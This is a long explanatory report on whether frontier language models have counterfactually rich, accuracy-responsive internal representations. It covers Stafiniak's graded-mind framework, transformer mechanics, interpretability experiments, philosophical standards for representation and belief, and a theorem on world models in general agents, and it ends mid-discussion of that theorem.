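# Do Current Frontier AI Systems Have Counterfactually Rich, Accuracy-Responsive Internal Representations?

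## What the two criteria require and how they come in degrees

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these may be internal representations, which are states inside a system that stand for something and guide what the system does. Philosophers call the state itself the "vehicle" to distinguish it from what it stands for.

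Counterfactual richness is the degree to which a system's representations support generalisation, new combinations and inference about situations that are new to it or contrary to fact. Accuracy-responsiveness is the degree to which a system keeps, revises or drops its representations according to how well they fit what they represent. The question is how far the strongest current models, usually called frontier models, have representations with both qualities.

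Most of the public argument has been about the blunter question of whether these systems have minds. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish inflationists, who hold that at least some everyday psychological descriptions of language models are warranted, from deflationists, who reject such descriptions. At first sight, deflationism is the more parsimonious view. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the deflationist picture, in which a model has tallied which words follow which on an enormous scale and approximates "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a giant table.

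Beckmann and Queloz object that the training task does not determine how a network performs it. Researchers have caught language models reciting training text verbatim and relying on shallow word statistics. They have also found much more structured mechanisms, and both can coexist in one model. Each camp can therefore cite real findings, and the dispute will make no progress as long as both expect a single answer for the whole model.

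People also use the key terms differently. TIME, in an article on whether AI has a mind, reported that some thinkers see mental properties as emerging gradually, without a sharp boundary. One of them, Levin, finds it useful to credit both plants and AIs with minds. Others think mind is inseparable from consciousness. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, calls experts "deeply divided" over, among other things, whether AI systems have genuinely representational states at all. He proposes replacing the yes-or-no notion of belief with one that varies along several continuous dimensions. But he sets the question of representation aside, so his paper supports grading beliefs without addressing whether representations can be graded.

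### Stafiniak's framework

The two criteria come, in this form, from Łukasz Stafiniak, who writes about programming, machine learning and philosophy on his personal site, lukstafi's blog. He stated them in 2026 in an essay, *What Is a Mental State?*, and more fully in a draft, *Minds by Degrees*. Both name Claude, Anthropic's language model, as co-author, and the draft's subtitle credits the text to one version, Claude Fable 5. Part of the case that language models have rich internal states therefore comes from a language model, which is a good reason to check it against outside evidence.

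This framework is one person's proposal, not an accepted standard. In a forum comment under the name lukstafi, Stafiniak describes himself as someone who publishes articles written by language models, with "only around a couple followers". Philosophers have proposed rival standards, and some doubt that content is a real property of internal states. Stafiniak's criteria are useful because experiments can provide evidence about whether a system meets them.

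Stafiniak and Claude think the yes-or-no question keeps going wrong because people answer it from whatever evidence lies nearest, such as a model's fluent talk about itself or its unlikeness to a brain. They compare "does it have a mind?" with "is it healthy?", a question whose useful answers are "profiles, not bits". A mind, on their account, is a system with five properties, each in some degree:

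- Its states work together as a single economy (organisational unity).
- Its vehicles have an inner structure that makes them counterfactually rich.
- It maintains and revises those vehicles in response to their accuracy.
- It runs simulations, and the results feed back into its own processing (internality).
- Its states carry structure at several levels, and much of its inference works below the level that fixes exactly what a state refers to.

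The degrees are partly independent, so a system can do well on one property and badly on another. Stafiniak and Claude offer the list of five properties as a theory that evidence could overturn. A system that strictly lacks one of the five but that psychology explains well would count against the theory, as would a system that has all five but that psychology does not help explain.

Richness and responsiveness together are not enough for a mind. One of the draft's own examples is a neural weather model that forecasters continually correct with fresh observations. Its internal states are learned and counterfactually rich, and the observations keep them accurate. But crediting the model with memories or preferences doesn't help anyone predict its behavior, and its forecasts go to human readers instead of back into its own processing. Even if a language model met both criteria to a high degree,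 that would leave open whether it has a mind, let alone whether it is conscious.

### The contrast cases

Stafiniak explains richness largely through examples of things that lack it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room and switches the heating, so its state both tracks the temperature and has an effect. But that state can't support what-if inference, doesn't combine with other states to yield anything new, and is useless outside the range for which the maker calibrated it. A lookup table lacks richness because it only returns stored answers to stored questions. A behaviour tree, the branching set of rules that steers many video-game characters, handles only the cases its designer foresaw.

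The earlier essay also counts simple classifiers among the failures, an example the later draft omits. This case is less clear, because a spam filter can sort messages it has never seen, which is a kind of generalisation. But the filter cannot reuse its internal state for "contains a suspicious link" in another task, and such reuse in new combinations separates the rich cases from the poor ones.

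The draft proposes testing whether a neural network's internal structure supports systematic recombination beyond the range of its training data or breaks down into stored pairs of input and output. A network that had merely memorised its data would fail, whatever its design. Stafiniak and Claude hold that frontier models pass, and that this is an empirical finding, but they appeal to interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) only in general terms and cite no particular experiment.

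"Counterfactual richness" also has an older and narrower use. In Seth's theory of perception, as Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014) describe it in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, the brain predicts what its senses would register under many possible actions. Having many such predictions is supposed to explain why seeing a real object differs from a synaesthetic experience. Stafiniak's criterion covers any situation beyond a system's experience and does not address what experience is like.

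For accuracy-responsiveness, the draft requires that a system reorganise its states when they fail and consolidate them when they succeed. The system needs consolidation for states to last long enough to be useful, and reorganisation to correct early mistakes. Accuracy can mean successful prediction, agreement with other representations or a match with incoming data. A system without a body can qualify, since it can check its representations against one another.

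The contrast cases here come from a three-level scale that *What Is a Mental State?* borrows from philosophical dialogues by Michal Ryszard Wojcik. At the lowest level, a camera that fires when something moves only reacts. At the second, a thermostat steers toward a target, but in a way its maker fixed, so if its sensor reads three degrees too high, the error will persist. A system reaches the top level only if it can rebuild its own means of guidance.

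In their draft, Stafiniak and Claude judge that language models meet this criterion in a strong sense during training and in a weaker but real sense afterward. A trained model can still adjust to what a conversation contains, check its answers for consistency and revise intermediate conclusions.

The overall verdict also separates richness from responsiveness. A bare forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to predicted next token, has rich vehicles but limited responsiveness at run time. A deployed system, meaning the model plus memory, tools, lasting context and repeated self-correction, sits "considerably further out" on unity, responsiveness and internality. The verdict does not list richness among these gains, apparently because tools and memory give a system more ways to correct its states without making those states richer.

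### Degrees without Stafiniak

The earlier essay acknowledges that it sets no threshold for either criterion, but this gap is less serious because the idea that representation comes in degrees has other support. Philosophers of cognitive science reached the idea by considering the brain, and Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio proposed a continuum of representation in 1994. Later published work draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors, to argue that two features of representations, structural similarity and decoupling, are graded.

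A representation has structural similarity to what it represents when the relations among its parts match the relations among the things represented, and the system can use that match. A street map meets both conditions because distances on paper correspond to distances on the ground, and a walker can use them. The similarity increases with the number of usable relations and with how finely each part can vary. For example, a map with ten sizes of dot for towns ranks them by size in more detail than a map with two, which only separates large towns from small ones.

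Decoupling is independence from present stimulation. Activity in the retina mostly follows the light falling on it. The brain areas active during daydreams operate largely without sensory input. The primary visual cortex lies somewhere between, since it receives signals from both the eye and higher brain areas.

On this analysis, detail and accuracy can vary independently. "Rain at ten past three" can be wrong on a day when "rain this afternoon" is right. A language model could likewise have very rich states while doing little to keep them correct, which is roughly how Stafiniak describes the bare forward pass. The argument about brains assumes that brains contain representations, and the degrees it describes apply to features of those representations, not to representation itself. The closest link to language models is decoupling, because a system can reason about an absent situation only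 with states that the present input does not determine.

### How a transformer computes

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that transformers are the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Beckmann and Queloz note that the transformer design is publicly documented for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gemini, that Anthropic's research papers imply it for Claude, and that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

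Processing starts with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. This vector becomes a running total for that position, the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of layers, and every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If h is the stream before a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the stream after it is

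h + A(h) + M(h + A(h)),

where A stands for attention and M for a component called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position it computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every earlier position. It converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to mix the earlier positions' "values", and adds the result to the current stream. The vector for "bank" is therefore different near "mud" and "fish" than near "loan". The MLP works on one position at a time. It combines the information attention has gathered and adds associated information from the model's learned parameters, so that "Golden Gate" plus "Bridge" can bring in "San Francisco". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network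 again.

Researchers look for meaning mainly in directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction that corresponds to a property or concept, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the feature is active. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

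Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions that represent them overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues class the idea that models overlap features this way as a hypothesis, along with the idea that concepts are straight directions, which works well in many cases and fails in others.

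Attention and the MLPs compute their outputs using the model's weights, which are numbers that an algorithm repeatedly adjusts during training to reduce the error in the model's predictions. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the activations and the growing text change. If a user mentions that a meeting has moved to Thursday, that information is stored in activations the model computed from the sentence, and it is lost when the sentence drops out of the text.

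The model also cannot rewrite the activations at an earlier position. Later positions can read them through attention, but any correction has to be a new state that outweighs the old one. The mechanical reason for Stafiniak's split verdict is that the process that responds most strongly to error has stopped by the time anyone uses the model.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Interpretability researchers use "counterfactual" to describe experiments on the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the standard experiment, the interchange intervention, as setting an internal variable to the value it would have on a different input. For example, researchers might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy one internal state from the Colosseum run into the same place in the Eiffel Tower run and let the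 computation finish. If the output changes from Paris to Rome, that state carried the location and later layers used it. In these experiments, the researchers, rather than the model, ask what would happen if the state were different. A thermostat would pass this kind of test, since bending its strip by hand can turn on the heating.

In the study of reasoning, a counterfactual concerns the world. Grimaldi (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, distinguishes three levels of causal thinking and argues that none reduces to the one below. Association is knowing which things occur together. Intervention is knowing what follows if someone acts. Counterfactual reasoning is working out what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that counterfactual reasoning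 differs from intervention because the reasoner has to work out the alternative using what the actual outcome reveals about hidden background conditions.

For example, suppose a seedling's growth in centimetres equals twice the litres of water it receives plus a contribution from its soil, which averages 1 cm. How much a seedling will grow if the gardener withholds water is a question about intervention, and the best estimate is 1 cm. Now suppose a particular seedling received one litre and grew 5 cm. Its soil must have contributed 3 cm, so it would have grown 3 cm without water. Reaching this counterfactual answer requires combining the general rule with what actually happened to that seedling.

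Counterfactual richness requires inference about the world. Experiments that swap activations can show whether a particular internal state carries out this inference or the model reaches the same answer by a shortcut.

### Steps for grading the evidence

Because no threshold is available, very different kinds of evidence need to be put in order before they can support a verdict. The steps below are this report's own ordering, and neither Stafiniak nor anyone else has proposed them as a standard. They draw on a spectrum that Barez and colleagues describe, which runs from observing what a model does, to locating information inside it, to establishing how its computations produce the behaviour.

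For counterfactual richness:

1. *Information is present.* A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, can read the property out. The model itself may make no use of it.
2. *The model uses the information.* When researchers change the state, the output changes in the way its supposed meaning predicts.
3. *The information recombines in new cases.* The same state does its job in combinations that the training data did not supply.
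4. *It supports what-if inference against learned fact.* Given a premise that contradicts what it has learned, the model derives what would follow, and the learned fact survives for later use.

Thermostats and lookup tables have states that causally affect their outputs, so they reach step 2 but no further. Showing that a language model uses some piece of information is therefore necessary to establish richness, but it does not distinguish the model from the cases Stafiniak wants to exclude.

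For accuracy-responsiveness:

1. *Training shapes states toward accuracy.* This is a fact about a system's history. A printed atlas owes its accuracy to generations of corrections, and it cannot correct itself.
2. *States change with evidence in the prompt.* If a story moves the key from the drawer to the shelf, the model's state for the key's location should move too.
3. *The system detects errors and corrects them.* This includes its own errors, and cases in which nobody has pointed out the mistake.
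4. *The system maintains the fit over long tasks.* Its picture of the situation stays correct over hours of work, as files change and early assumptions turn out false.

A system does not have to meet these steps in order. A coding agent may repair its program because an automatic test failed, even though nothing inside the model itself had registered a fault. Any grade at step 3 must therefore specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the deployed system. Step 4 is hard to study from the inside because most circuit-tracing techniques explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues point out, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. Evidence about long tasks therefore comes mainly from observing what systems do.

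A model can also meet the criteria to different degrees for different abilities. If Beckmann and Queloz are right that one model mixes rote recall with structured computation, it may use rich internal states to track the pieces on a chessboard but answer a trivia question from something close to a lookup table. The model's age and size matter too. An experiment on a small transformer can show what the architecture can learn, but we need separate evidence that a frontier model has learned it.

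## Competing standards for saying that a system represents something

Suppose researchers feed a language model thousands of true and false sentences and find a direction in its activations that separates them. "Paris is in France" falls clearly on the true side and "Paris is in Spain" on the false side. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two sentences, but whether the model represents Paris as being in France depends on what representation requires, and philosophers have given several answers.

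The best-known reason for doubt concerns models that learn from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a super-intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate desert islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering for one of the speakers. Its replies are convincing, but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller think it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with the fruit. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether a language model could make this kind of connection from text alone.

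### Correspondence that the system exploits

He starts from theories that ground representation in structural correspondence, the match between relations that lets a walker navigate by a street map. The matching relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that fire for neighbouring places strongly excite one another, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of those places. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network offline to find the shortest way to a goal.

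Such correspondences easily arise by chance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Williams therefore warns against inferring content from a correspondence alone. Drawing on Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he adds two requirements. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success at its task must depend on how closely that relation matches the external one. Shea illustrates the need for causal sensitivity with the colour of neurons. Even if the hues of someone's neurons matched something in the environment, they would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to hue.

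There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave models a prompt that names Paris as the capital of France and then asks for the capital of Poland. In certain layers the models added a particular vector, which changed a would-be answer of "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector during runs about other countries, it pushed "China" toward "Beijing" and "Somalia" toward "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model works out the offset between the two names in the example and applies it to the new country:

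Warsaw ≈ Poland + (Paris − France),

where each name stands for a vector of activations. If so, the relation between the "Paris" and "France" vectors does real work. The experiment established that the added vector matters, which is a weaker result.

It is harder to show that success depends on matching the world, because text also contains patterns linking cities and countries. "Paris" often appears near "France", so a model's internal geometry could resemble geography only because it tracks word statistics that do. Williams suggests looking at cases where the word statistics and the facts differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Researchers could adjust the activations at some layer to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics instead, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

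What counts as helping depends on how the developers trained the model. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that went on answering "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but still right about what people write. Williams argues that this answer is a success if the model has learned only to predict text, since its training would not have penalised a falsehood that people were likely to write. But developers usually train assistants further on human ratings, and raters mark down false answers, so for a model trained this way "Warsaw" is a failure. The argument is good, but raters reward what they believe is true, so this training favours accurate answers only to the extent that the raters know the facts.

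Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment to the one proposed. They found directions in two models that encoded the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed the activations away from a city's correct coordinates, the models became much worse at completing sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Both models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, were older and had not been trained on human ratings, and the researchers did not run the comparison with word statistics. The results make it plausible that small models represent "Paris is in France" by the structural standard, but whether frontier models do is still an open question.

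### Information that can be wrong

An older family of theories starts with the information that one thing carries about another. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable when there is smoke. But a representation must be capable of error, and smoke from a stage machine is not mistaken about anything.

Harding (2023) built this into a standard for language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) summarise it as three requirements: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses them in the right way for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding's examples come from grammar. After the word "People", a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". If researchers edit its state for "People" from plural to singular and "is" becomes more probable than "are", the model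 was using that state to track number. The edited state also illustrates misrepresentation, since the word in the prompt is still plural.

To apply the same procedure to Paris, researchers would push the activation for "Paris is in France" to the false side and see whether the model starts to deny the sentence. If it does, the direction carries information, has a use and can be wrong. This standard is easier to meet than the structural one because it applies to a single state, so the state for Paris need not be related in any particular way to the states for Lyon or Warsaw. For the same reason, the standard is a weaker guide to counterfactual richness, which depends on states combining with one another.

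However, the information a state carries does not settle whether the state is about the city or only about the habits of people who write about the city. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, discusses this question. Williams reports that they, too, consider structural correspondence insufficient, and that they reach a similar conclusion about training, namely that the feedback a model receives is relevant to which task it is performing, and so to whether the accuracy of its states depends on the world or only on text.

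### From representing to believing

A state can represent something without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for a belief-like state, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* What researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* The decoded beliefs are consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to logical combinations of sentences.
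- *Uniformity.* The same method of decoding works in different domains.
- *Use.* The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A probe can meet the accuracy standard by accident. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones well, but the sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes were detecting something that coincided with truth in the original data. A probe can also meet the coherence standard without tracking truth, because "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify" follow nearly the same logic as "this is true".

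To pass all four conditions, the Paris direction would have to place "Paris is not in France" on the false side and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" on the true side. It would also have to work for sentences about numbers and plants. To test use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine researchers pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on the belief. The equivalent test for Paris would push the model's state for "Paris is in France" toward falsity and ask which language a visitor should learn.

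They admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track truth piecemeal, with a different direction for each subject, and it would have beliefs in some sense, though not in any one place. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a hint of this when the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the one for negative statements.

None of the four conditions requires a model to change its mind. The standard Bayesian rule for doing so is

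P₁(H) = P₀(H | E),

which says that after learning E, confidence in a hypothesis H should equal the earlier confidence in H on the supposition that E is true. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this rule but leave open whether beliefs in a language model must follow anything like it, partly because probing methods for comparing beliefs over time were not yet mature. A model could therefore have accurate states that it never revises. Accuracy-responsiveness demands something that even this strict standard leaves out.

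### Representations without settled dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), discuss belief revision using an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that anyone who believes something is obliged to give it up when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A state that a system cannot revise is therefore not a belief. A model might then seem to have no beliefs, since its weights stay fixed after training.

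They reply by distinguishing standing representations, which are stored in the weights, from occurrent ones, which exist in the activations while the model processes a prompt. Occurrent representations respond to evidence. If a prompt reports a treaty that gives Paris to Belgium, the model can reason from that for the rest of the conversation. But its standing representation still places Paris in France, and the model will start the next conversation with that representation. They conclude that, on Helton's argument, language models could have occurrent beliefs but not standing ones.

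Most of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper surveys the main theories of representation, from which they collect five conditions: a state carries information, affects what the system does, takes part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirrors the structure of its subject, and comes out of a selective process such as evolution or training. They argue that language models satisfy all five and so have robust internal representations. On some theories, a state represents cats only if cats cause it in the right way, which seems to rule out a model that has only read about them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causal links can be indirect, since cats cause text about cats and the text shapes the model. They add that a barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They have no strong view on what the octopus represents,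 but they think a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about the world behind the messages.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for any single model. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on small transformers trained on board games or arithmetic, on GPT-3 and Llama-2, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Few of the systems they survey have passed tests for all five conditions. They acknowledge negative results, including incoherent internal maps in models trained to navigate a city. They hold that the conditions come in degrees, and that a Roomba may satisfy some of them a little while language models satisfy them much more.

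Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents break a goal into parts, write and test programs, and try again when a plan fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent believes about the code. But users set the goals, many sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. Products that keep a memory between sessions weaken the objection about memory but not the one about wording, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious. The variation might arise because each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, or because the model has a single aim, such as pleasing the user. On their view, the model represents that Paris is in France, but whether it believes this is an open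 question.

### Whether content is more than a gloss

Frances Egan questions an assumption shared by all these standards, that there is a fact about what a state represents. As Stafiniak explains in the essay on lukstafi's blog, Egan accepts that computational structures are real and cause behaviour. She denies only that they stand in some further, substantive relation to the things they are supposedly about. She regards content as a gloss that theorists add because it is useful for a particular explanation, and the same state could have a different content, or none, in another context. On this view, "encodes 'Paris is in France'" is a convenient label for a state with certain causes and effects.

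Stafiniak and Claude answer that the structures used in inference are real whether or not they have definite referents. As evidence, they cite a 2025 experiment in which Schwartz and colleagues had people judge arguments that were invalid because a word changed its sense halfway through. Participants accepted the arguments more often when the word was like "dinner", which can mean an event or the food, than when it was like "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The proposed explanation is that people reason with one underspecified representation of "dinner" that is neutral between its senses, but have two separate representations for "bat". Stafiniak and Claude argue that a mere gloss would not produce this difference.

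But Egan can easily reply that the difference comes from the structures, which she already accepts as real, and go on treating content as a gloss. The experiment tested people, so a similar effect in a language model would have to be shown separately. Stafiniak and Claude claim only that the result shifts the burden of proof.

Her challenge barely affects counterfactual richness, because researchers can test whether states generalise and combine in new ways without first deciding what the states are about. It matters more for accuracy, which is always accuracy about something. If no fact determines whether the state for Warsaw concerns the city or the word, then no fact determines whether the unnoticed move to Kraków makes it inaccurate. Stafiniak and Claude allow accuracy to mean successful prediction or agreement among representations, which avoids this difficulty, but a model that faithfully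 predicts a popular falsehood would then count as accurate.

### Looking inside or watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a different objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They accept the question but reject the usual way of answering it, because they think methods for finding mental states inside a model are too fragile to use alone. One reason is that researchers choose the labels. A probe for truth might instead detect whether experts widely believe a statement, and in work on the board game Othello, classifying squares relative to whose turn it is gives very different results from classifying them as black or white.

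Friedman and Duede also distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled enough to act on, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Acceptances guide action and must be reasonably consistent, so a state could pass many of the tests for belief and still be an acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since a belief holds steady across contexts and responds to evidence, while an acceptance shifts with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to detect the difference.

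They want research to start from behaviour in varied settings, with changes to the prompts, the tools, the training and how much of the conversation the model retains. Their precedent comes from studies of weakly electric fish. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The researchers had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

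In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, by contrast, Grzankowski criticises a prominent study of GPT by Microsoft engineers for treating the model as a black box. He recommends examining activations and weights to learn what a model represents and which algorithms it runs. His position is the stronger one for counterfactual richness, because behaviour alone could not distinguish Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine from a system that reasons. The case for relying on behaviour is stronger for accuracy-responsiveness, which concerns what happens when evidence or stakes change. Friedman and Duede also see a role for interpretability, though a smaller one than its practitioners expect.

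Some sceptics would dismiss any finding of either kind, arguing that the model is only predicting tokens. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin calls this the "mindless machines" view and answers it with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. The human sense of temperature can be described by its purpose, by the procedure that compares the activity of warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves that carry it out. Describing the nerves does not make the other descriptions false. Similarly, a correct account of a language model's matrix multiplication does not rule out a psychological account of the model, though it gives no reason to accept one.

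Others treat talk of a model's beliefs as "mere roleplay", useful in the way it is useful to discuss what Hamlet wants. Shevlin objects that an actor with real intentions explains what the character does. If a language model has nothing equivalent to the actor, he argues, something else must explain why predictions based on its supposed beliefs succeed. Researchers could use the Paris direction to investigate this by asking a model to write as someone who is bad at geography and puts Paris in Spain. If the direction still registered France, the model would be keeping the fact separate from the role. Shevlin's replies answer objections to attributing beliefs to models, but they do not show that models represent anything, since he sets content aside. Still, he thinks a state might be more or less belief-like depending partly on its responsiveness to evidence and its "inferential promiscuity",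 or how readily it combines with many other states. These two dimensions are similar to Stafiniak's two criteria.

### The weather forecaster

Stafiniak's hard case, the learned weather model that takes in fresh observations, is a good test of what all these standards measure. The model's internal states mirror the atmosphere, and the more closely they do, the better its forecasts are. It can be wrong, for example by predicting a storm that never arrives, and new observations regularly correct it. The octopus objection doesn't apply, because instruments connect the model to the atmosphere. The model represents the weather by the structural and informational standards, and arguably has a better claim to do so than a language model has to represent Paris.

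It does much worse by the standards for belief. It has no sentences to negate or join, so most of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by coherence doesn't apply, and it has no dispositions to act on its forecasts. A system can therefore score high on richness and responsiveness without having beliefs.

Stafiniak and Claude once excluded such systems by requiring that a simulation be the system's own. They now exclude the forecaster because psychology does not help to explain it, which they attribute to its outputs going only to people. But some outputs usually do feed back into it, since the latest short-range forecast supplies the first estimate of the current weather, which new observations then adjust. Stafiniak and Claude partly anticipate this by discounting connections that engineers install for outside purposes. They also accept that a forecaster that had learned to feed its predictions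 into its own updates would be, to that degree, minimally minded. The difference between the forecaster and a minded system therefore depends on how much feeds back and how it came to do so, and neither criterion measures that.

### Findings that would separate the standards

If altering the Paris direction changed nothing a model did, the direction would not count as a representation under any of the standards. Results that meet some standards but not others would be more informative. If the alteration changed answers about Paris, but the relations among the model's states for different cities had no effect, the result would satisfy Harding's requirements and fail the structural standard. If the relations did have an effect, the comparison between real capitals and word statistics would show whether the model uses a pattern in the world or in text. Researchers would have to run that comparison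 on a model trained with human ratings and score the answers for truth.

Negation and inference separate representation from belief. A direction that controls the answer to "Is Paris in France?" but has no influence on which language the model recommends to a visitor would meet the informational standard but not the standard for use. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers could make the consequences of a mistake worse while holding the evidence fixed, then hold the consequences fixed and supply good evidence that the border has moved. If the state is a belief, it should stay the same in the first condition and change in the second. The second condition also directly tests accuracy-responsiveness, provided the researchers include weak evidence as well, since a model that changed Paris's location whenever a prompt told it to would be responding to instructions rather than to evidence.

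Egan could accept any of these results and redescribe it in terms of structures, causes and effects. She could still use the experiments to decide which gloss is worth using, because "represents where Paris is" and "represents what people write about Paris" lead to different predictions about what happens if the capital moves.

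## What mathematical theorems say capable agents must have learned

The experiments proposed so far all require examining a particular model. Some theorists have taken a more general approach, proving that any system that performs well enough must contain certain information, whatever its design. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that an intelligent machine could react directly to its surroundings, without an internal model.

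Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept something like Conant and Ashby's conclusion but reject their proof, because a controller that did the same thing in every situation could meet its conditions. Their own theorem shows that an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, must have learned to predict its environment if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. The proof also gives a method for reconstructing those predictions from the agent's choices.

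### Recovering probabilities from choices

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of all these transition probabilities with limited error. This definition is stricter than one that counts any internal map of the current state.

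A simple goal is to reach some state, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

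Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and an outsider wants to learn this number from the agent. The outsider sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways, each of which involves pressing a button and then pulling the lever 50 times. If the agent presses the red button first, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times, and if it presses the green button first, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. The agent can't influence how many times the hatch opens in 50 pulls, so its only decision is which alternative to attempt, and the first button it presses reveals that decision.

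Green is almost certain to succeed when k is 5, and red is almost certain to succeed when k is 25. The outsider raises k one step at a time and notes where the agent switches from green to red. A perfect agent switches at 15, the median number of openings, which gives an estimate of 15/50, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must therefore switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate is still between 0.28 and 0.32. The outsider recovers the whole model by repeating this procedure for every state, action and outcome.

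### How accurate the model has to be

Fifty attempts correspond to a goal of depth 101, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first button press adds one. For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Raising the failure rate δ to 0.5 increases this bound only to 0.1, so an agent that does half as well as possible on long goals must still encode a fairly accurate model. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks toward zero as the goals get deeper.

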